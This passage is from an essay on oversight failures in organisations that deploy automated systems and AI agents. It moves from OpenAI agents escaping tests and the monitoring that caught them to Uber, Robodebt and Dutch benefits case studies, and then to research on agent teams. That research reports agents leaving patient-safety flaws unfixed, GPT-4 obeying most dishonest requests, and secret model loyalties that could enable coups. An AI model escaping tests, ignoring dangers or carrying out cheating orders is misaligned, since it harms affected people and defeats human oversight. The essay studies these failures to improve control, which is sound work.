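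California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from tests, and is seeking a court order requiring safeguards. The lawsuit could bring out unpublished internal messages, including any that show who advised what on 27 June.

### Learning, normalisation of deviance or both

Those messages would help to settle whether OpenAI had begun to normalise deviance. On three occasions between late May and early July, it continued or resumed work after a warning, but repeated mistakes alone don't meet Vaughan's definition. At NASA, each safe return made the next flight with damaged seals easier to approve. If OpenAI's staff argued in June that the models had been doing this for weeks without causing harm, the same process was happening much faster. If they had never heard about what happened in May, structural secrecy is the better explanation.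 The public record supports structural secrecy as the explanation for July but doesn't show which explanation fits June.

The case that OpenAI learned from the incident is stronger. It gave up training time, accepted a large continuing cost for monitoring, held back a model and responded much faster in September than it had in the summer. However, monitors caught the September escape, so that incident tested only the automated part of the new system. The summer's failure began when people noticed something and did not get word to the right colleagues, and the October dismissals may have made people less willing to report what they notice.

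A quiet period would not prove much at first either. Suppose that, without any improvement, OpenAI would suffer a serious escape every ten weeks on average, at random intervals. It would still have a 37% chance of going ten weeks without one, and about a 5% chance of going 30 weeks. During those first 30 weeks, outsiders would learn more from how the company uses its new rules: how many severe alerts led to a pause, how many alerts responders dismissed as false, and who approved each restart. NASA's reforms after Challenger weakened as money for oversight shrank, so it would be an early reason for concern if OpenAI used a smaller share of its computing power for monitoring and better monitors did not explain the drop.

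## Failures in organisations that deployed automated systems

An organisation can do great harm with much simpler technology than the models OpenAI was testing. Official inquiries have examined three cases in detail: a fatal crash during Uber's self-driving tests, and campaigns by the Australian and Dutch governments to recover benefits from people who often owed little or nothing. Uber's system did all the driving, the Dutch benefits office used a self-learning model to help choose whom to check, and the Australian scheme used little more than division.

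### One safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the driving system for its own use and was still developing it. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch for mistakes.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes how an Uber car hit a pedestrian, Herzberg. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false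 alarm, and to leave the driver to deal with a real emergency. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, but people are very poor at monitoring reliable machines, and Uber relied on the driver's monitoring as its main safeguard.

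Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Later tests suggested that the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

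The driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. If two people each independently looked away a third of the time, both would be looking away at the same time only 11% of the trip. A colleague in the next seat would probably also have discouraged her from watching television.

Uber's cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a possible offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 supervisors caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The division had no safety manager, so its head of operations did that job too, without experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for keeping the cars running and for judging whether they were safe.

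Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the division, emailed its head, other executives and lawyers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Miller warned that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that several backup drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained. According to MyJoyOnline, he also complained that senior managers left incident logs unread for days or weeks, and proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85% and stopping tests after every accident. Packt adds that he wanted two people in every car and everyone on the project to be able to ground the fleet.

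Miller's email reached people who could have stopped the tests that day, though five days was a short time to reorganise the test programme.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered that its permission to test there be suspended. The company resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. A new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

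Uber created a safety department independent of the development team and hired experienced people to run it. Any employee could report a concern and request a halt to testing, but this was weaker than the right to stop work that Miller had proposed.

The board concluded that these reforms only began to address the problem. Uber expected to need four or five years to put a full safety management system in place, but it sold the division to a rival, Aurora, in January 2021. Nobody can know whether the reforms would have lasted if Uber had returned to faster roads and a larger fleet. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

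### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare, began with pilots in 2015 and ended in November 2019. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, republished in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. People had to explain any difference online. If they did not, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period worked, which was sometimes recorded as a whole year, and calculated a debt.

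Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and received benefits for the other half. The software would average the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, giving A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, it would calculate an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The person would get a bill for A$2,275, plus a 10% penalty, even though they owed nothing.

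Officials had earlier treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It left its compliance team's telephone number off the notices so that people would have to respond online. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

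### How officials dealt with doubts about Robodebt

The scheme was unlawful because entitlement depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, raised this concern in late 2014. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that the scheme needed none. Its drafters had left out any mention of averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change.

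The media reported many false debts in December 2016 and January 2017. Ministers responded by attacking the critics, and the policy department obtained new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law or case. Officials gave this advice to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, and at first withheld the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman eventually saw both but did not question the scheme's legality in his April 2017 report. Ministers then used the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible. The department neither acted on the draft nor had it finalised.

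Some staff had objected from the start. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Other public servants told the Commission that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department about the wrong debts the process was producing, but the scheme continued.

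Vaughan thought NASA's managers were sincere about Challenger, but the Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide that Robodebt had no legal basis. A better reporting channel does little when managers already have the information and want to conceal it. Commissioner Catherine Holmes doubted that reform could succeed without the government's support, because "culture is set from the top down".

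### Redress and reform in Australia

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, the largest in an Australian class action. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people are due to receive tax-free compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that in September Parliament passed the bill that protects the payments.

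The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments consult front-line staff when designing a programme, and that managers review and answer what those staff report. It also recommended that senior officials at Services Australia, the benefits agency, spend time in front-line jobs. Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, and Cabinet proposals should include any advice on whether new legislation was needed. The Commission also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Services Australia reports that the government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle.

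Later events cast doubt on how much has changed. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers. A 2022 law required officials to consider each person's circumstances first, but the agencies had not changed their automated process to comply. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for unlawful benefit suspensions, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). The new safeguards had not kept the system within the law, whatever part software played in those suspensions.

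### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office helps parents pay for childcare. Between about 2005 and 2019, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far more money from them than they owed.

From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application contained errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but were not shown why the scores were high. For several years the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a factor, which made foreign parents more likely to be checked. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

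A check could ruin a family because the office applied an all-or-nothing rule to the result. If a family received €10,000 in a year and was supposed to contribute €1,000 itself, but could prove that it had paid only €700, the office could demand the whole €10,000 back because of the missing €300. It also refused payment plans to parents it classed as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. The model does not explain every case, since investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency of fraud.

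In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the office, wrote that it had acted wrongly in one such group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the office's handling of the same group that August. But the Council of State, the highest court for benefits cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until it ruled in October 2019 that the office could reduce a demand in proportion to the error.

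By then journalists and a few members of parliament had made the affair a national scandal. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned over the affair the next month. Recognised victims each receive at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress by 2025, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, so the minimum payments alone come to over €1.2 billion. Many families were still waiting for full compensation years after the resignation.

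### Who knew and who could act

| | Uber in Tempe | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated part | All the driving, under a person's supervision | Data matching and averaging, with no machine learning | A self-learning model chose some of the cases to check |
| People harmed | One killed | About 381,000 refunded | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| Who knew of the danger | A manager, and the executives he emailed | Lawyers, staff, senior officials and tribunal members | A legal adviser, her superiors and the Ombudsman |
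| Who could stop it | Uber's executives; Arizona's governor | Ministers and department heads; the Federal Court | Ministers and the benefits office; the Council of State |
| What finally did | The death | Two court cases and the government's own top legal adviser | Press and parliamentary pressure; a change in the court's position |

In all three cases, managers or officials knew of serious problems before the harm ended. The people who could stop the work were usually the ones who wanted it to continue, whether to test more cars, save money or catch fraud.

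### Whether front-line discretion would have helped

Robodebt's designers largely removed the manual reviews that had protected people from false debts. In the Netherlands, an official with the power to demand €300 instead of €10,000 could have kept a small error from ruining a family. Both cases strongly support local discretion over individual claims, as Hayek's argument suggests.

But discretion takes time. If a careful review takes three hours, reviewing 20,000 cases a week would require 1,600 full-time staff working 37.5 hours each. Robodebt's savings depended on avoiding that expense. To restore real discretion, the department would have had to go back to pursuing far fewer cases, such as those most likely to involve a large overpayment.

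Formal authority to intervene is also not enough. Uber's safety driver could brake at any time, but she wasn't watching the road. Dutch officials who reviewed applications with high risk scores had to guess what was wrong with them. An official who already suspected a family of fraud might also have used extra discretion against that family.

Supporters of clear law and strong courts can point out that two Federal Court cases ended Robodebt after staff objections had failed to. In September 2019, while one case was still running, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The minister abandoned the practice in November, about five years after the first internal legal warning, and the court confirmed the legal position as part of a settlement. The Australian law had been clear enough throughout, but for most of that time nobody with the power to enforce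 it did so.

The Dutch case is harder to reconcile with this view. Parents went to court and lost because the judges themselves had adopted the harsh interpretation of the law. Arizona law required very little of Uber. A company testing a car with a person inside did not have to submit a safety plan for approval.

In Australia, the individual judgements of tribunal members could have helped keep the department within the law. Some members set aside debts because averaging income could not prove them. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the important ones and bringing them to senior officials' attention, so that a ruling for one person could help others with the same problem.

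An agency could also set in advance an error rate that would suspend the scheme, much as software companies use an error budget. Suppose staff check 200 randomly chosen debts a month, and the agency must stop issuing new ones if more than 10 are wrong. If 20% of all debts are wrong, the sample should contain about 40 wrong ones, well above the limit. Random checks are better than counting appeals, because only about 40% of people in Robodebt's pilots contacted the agency. A body outside the department would have to run the checks, since senior officials had already concealed awkward legal advice.

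### Deployments that made room for judgement

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, is a more encouraging example. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of its clinics in Nairobi. An AI tool built on an OpenAI model read clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a red warning if it found a serious problem. The clinician still decided what to do. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

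Installing the software at Penda was not enough to make clinicians act on its warnings. At first, clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as those who could not see the warnings. Penda then had colleagues coach them and tracked how they responded, and their rate fell to about 20%. There was no clear difference between the two groups in how many patients later reported feeling better. OpenAI staff helped to write the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Penda did not have to withdraw the tool, and doing so would have been a harder test of its management.

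Lanzolla and colleagues describe an organisation whose risk team ran each new business-lending model on 100 existing client files. Managers who knew those clients compared the results with their own assessments. The developers investigated any disagreement, and the model went live only once they understood the reasons. Robodebt's designers, by contrast, launched the full online system without properly evaluating their pilot.

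Lanzolla and colleagues don't report how many bad loans or unfair refusals this prevented. A sample of 100 is also more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If a model makes a serious mistake in 5% of cases, the sample has a 99% chance of containing at least one. If it does so in one case in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, so the organisation was right to keep sampling after launch.

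## Organisations in which AI agents do much of the work

Every organisation described so far relied on people to notice trouble, even where software did part of the work. Some companies now give whole projects to teams of AI agents, which divide up a task, check one another's work and combine the results. Researchers can test the structure of such a team more thoroughly than that of a company, because they can change one rule and run the same team on the same task 30 times. Most of these tests use simulated work, but they show which lessons from human organisations also apply to teams of agents.

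### Agents that leave safety to one another

Developers train each model to behave well on its own, but a team of copies may behave less well. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents in 12 scenarios where profit conflicted with ethics, such as increasing a bank's lending profits. On average, the teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's ethical rules less closely.

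Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and treating 27 of them would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The researchers could therefore see which goal the agents sacrificed.

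One study used five of Anthropic's Claude models to compare a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught about 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone, or by testing the team on different work.

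Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished software, whether any had noticed that it endangered patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The coders' restraint was partly sensible, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work uninvited can also do harm.

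The most reliable remedy was for the manager to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to write a safety specification for all the coders. This brought the sepsis results back to the single agent's level and did nearly as well in the news task, except with one model. The safety lead alone helped unevenly, and the specification alone helped modestly. A group chat helped some models a little. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap with the single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

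In the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also did not help enough. Every sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck has a similar duty, but a sailor can see the danger and has one simple response to it. The coders had to test a whole system and decide what to change.

Srinivasan and colleagues also gave some consulting teams an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, as Barkett and colleagues recommend for human safety staff. With Claude Opus 4.1, these teams wrote more ethical proposals than a single agent did. All the tests used Claude models and took the single agent's choices as the standard, but a hospital might weigh cost against missed cases differently than that agent did.

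### One shared agent or one for each person

The agents in those teams worked towards common goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that act for different people who share something, such as a calendar or a computing budget. In 77 scenarios, they compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent.

A single shared agent did better than separate agents in all four settings tested. When up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, a shared Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. Larger teams were also more passive. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

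In a simulated clinic, agents had to book urgent patients before a deadline. When the facts showing the urgency arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 85% for the shared agent. In 80% of the teams' failures, at least one agent had all the facts, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them. Agents often had the information and still offered a later date, so better communication would not have been enough. Firmer instructions helped much more. Agents were instructed never to pass an urgent patient to an alternative service, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. This raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%.

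Remedies that worked in one setting could fail in another. Where nobody had been setting priorities, a team lead told to rank jobs by value greatly improved the use of the computing budget. In a test with group orders and bookings, agents often paid before reading a message about what one member of the group needed. Letting only a lead pay did not help, because the lead could also miss the message. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% met the member's request, compared with 46% when rerun without the software.

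A shared agent has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. It needs access to everyone's private information, and one mistake can affect them all. People with conflicting interests also may not trust the same agent to represent them.

### How errors spread through a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared centralised and decentralised coordination more directly. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, with the same tools and computing budget for each. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results. Agents in a decentralised team debate as equals. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct discussion. Independent agents work alone, and the system joins their answers without checking them.

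| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Centralised team | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid team | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Decentralised team | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |

The amplification figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers, so although they seem to favour central control, they don't show that it produces fewer wrong answers. Centralised and decentralised teams completed almost the same share of tasks, and neither clearly beat a single agent. Error amplification did not significantly predict success by itself once the researchers allowed for other features of coordination. The table most clearly supports checking the work before combining it.

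The type of task mattered more than whether control was central or decentralised. Centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could study news and company filings separately, but 50% worse at a planning game in which each step depended on the last. Burns and Stalker similarly concluded that no one type of management suits every firm. The AI models tested are now old, but the newer work by Srinivasan and colleagues gives no reason to assume that better models remove the problems of teamwork.

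### Copies that make the same mistakes

A checker is useful only if it catches errors that others miss, and a copy of the same model often won't. Two human reviewers who read the same summary can also miss the same errors, but their different educations and careers make this less likely.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated when small models estimated unknown quantities. On three of its four sets of questions, the correlation was about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and about 0.6 between answers from different models. Averaging the estimates of nine equally accurate agents would cut the typical error by 67% if their errors were independent, but by about 20% if the correlation were 0.6 and by less than 5% if it were 0.9. Mixing models therefore helps, but nine different models would still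 reduce error much less than nine independent agents.

More capable models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they were individually accurate or came from the same developer. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a model judged a teammate in the card game Hanabi, and they were all wrong at once far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Hard cases explained some of this excess, and the rest increased with the model's accuracy. A company that upgrades its agents could therefore get fewer mistakes but a larger share that no other copy catches.

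### People who give orders to machines

Using AI agents may also change how human managers behave. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die ten times in private. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others told a machine how to report them. They earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying.

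In the first experiment, with 597 people, about 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among people who had to write exact rules for the machine, such as which number to report after rolling a two. It fell to about 50% among those who chose examples to train the machine, and to about 15% among those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same.

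People who give an assistant a vague goal can profit from its lies without asking it to lie. The vagueness of the goal seems to matter more than whether the assistant is a machine. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people writing instructions in ordinary language requested more cheating from machines than from human assistants.

People were much less willing than GPT-4 to carry out dishonest requests. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that people obeyed only 42% of fully dishonest requests in the die task, even though refusing could cost them a bonus. OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In a similar test about tax evasion, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for GPT-4. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to each request was the most effective safeguard Köbis and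 colleagues tried, but it usually did not eliminate cheating.

The stakes were a few cents and the models were from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models. The findings about people are likely to hold for longer. A hospital manager who tells a team of agents to cut waiting times by 20% is in much the same position as a participant with the dial. The hospital could require managers to write and sign a list of methods the agents must not use, and it could keep a copy.

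### Who would refuse a wrongful order

Human assistants who refuse to cheat are an informal safeguard, which an organisation loses when it replaces them with AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument about the most extreme case, a coup. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. With advanced AI, leaders could have a workforce loyal only to them. Somebody could also build secret loyalties into a model, and others would struggle to detect them.

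Smaller abuses also depend on staff. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years despite objections from inside the government, so having people who can object doesn't guarantee that an abuse will be stopped. But the people who objected left written warnings and later testified to the Royal Commission, and there might have been no such witnesses if AI agents had done their jobs.

The gap in obedience between people and AI models grows when an order takes several of them to carry out. If five people would each obey with a probability of 42%, as in the die task, and they decide independently, the chance that all five obey is about 1%. Five copies of a model that obeys 93% of the time might all make the same choice, in which case the chance stays at 93%. The 1% estimate is probably too low, because real employees influence one another and a manager can replace those who refuse.

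One reply is that developers can train AI to refuse. On a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2025, Davidson discussed guardrails, monitoring and using AI to preserve checks and balances. The similarity between copies could then be an advantage, because a well-trained model would refuse in every office where it works, including those where human staff would have been too frightened to object. However, whoever controls the training could remove the refusal everywhere at once, whereas a leader would have to persuade or replace human staff one by one.

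An agent's refusal must also affect whether the work goes ahead. In the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, when some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. An organisation could prevent this by pausing the work whenever an agent refuses on ethical grounds, until a person outside the project has reviewed the case. It would need to limit this rule to serious matters, because false alarms would be a nuisance.

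Another reply is that agents leave records that are easier to inspect. Srinivasan and colleagues could search the transcript of every agent in every run, whereas investigators of human failures rely on emails and fallible memories. Such records would have made it much harder for Robodebt officials to hide legal advice. But the records help only if someone independent keeps them, since a leader who gives a wrongful order has a reason to delete the evidence.

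### Treating models as insiders

Satya Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should control models as they already control powerful employees. He reasons that any capable insider can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, even without bad intentions. He therefore wants companies to assume that a model is compromised, limit the harm it can do, and "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

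Under this proposal, the organisation that uses a model decides what it may see and do, and enforces those limits with software that the model cannot change. An authorised person can always pause or shut down a model mid-task. No model may be the only check on its own work, and each important action must leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. Companies would also test the whole system continually and tell those affected when it fails. Nadella also wants to be able to read models' reasoning, but warns that it may not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer.

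The proposal gives people the right to set limits and to stop the work, but it does not specify who should be able to order an emergency stop or who may approve a restart. OpenAI's August posts did not specify this either. A person must also notice the problem in time, which Uber's safety driver failed to do with only one car to watch. With a large team of agents, software will have to make many of the urgent stops. Nadella's recommendation to use several models is sensible, but the models share errors, which limits how well they can check one another.

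The comparison with employees is also limited because companies control human insiders partly through the threat of dismissal or prosecution, and an agent has no career to protect. Companies therefore have to rely more on restricting agents' access. An agent also has no job to lose by reporting a fault, yet the AI coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments still ignored dangers or left them to others. Protecting such agents from punishment would probably do little to encourage reporting, though the people who supervise them still need that protection. Clear responsibility and the authority to act on it seem to carry over better from human teams to agents.
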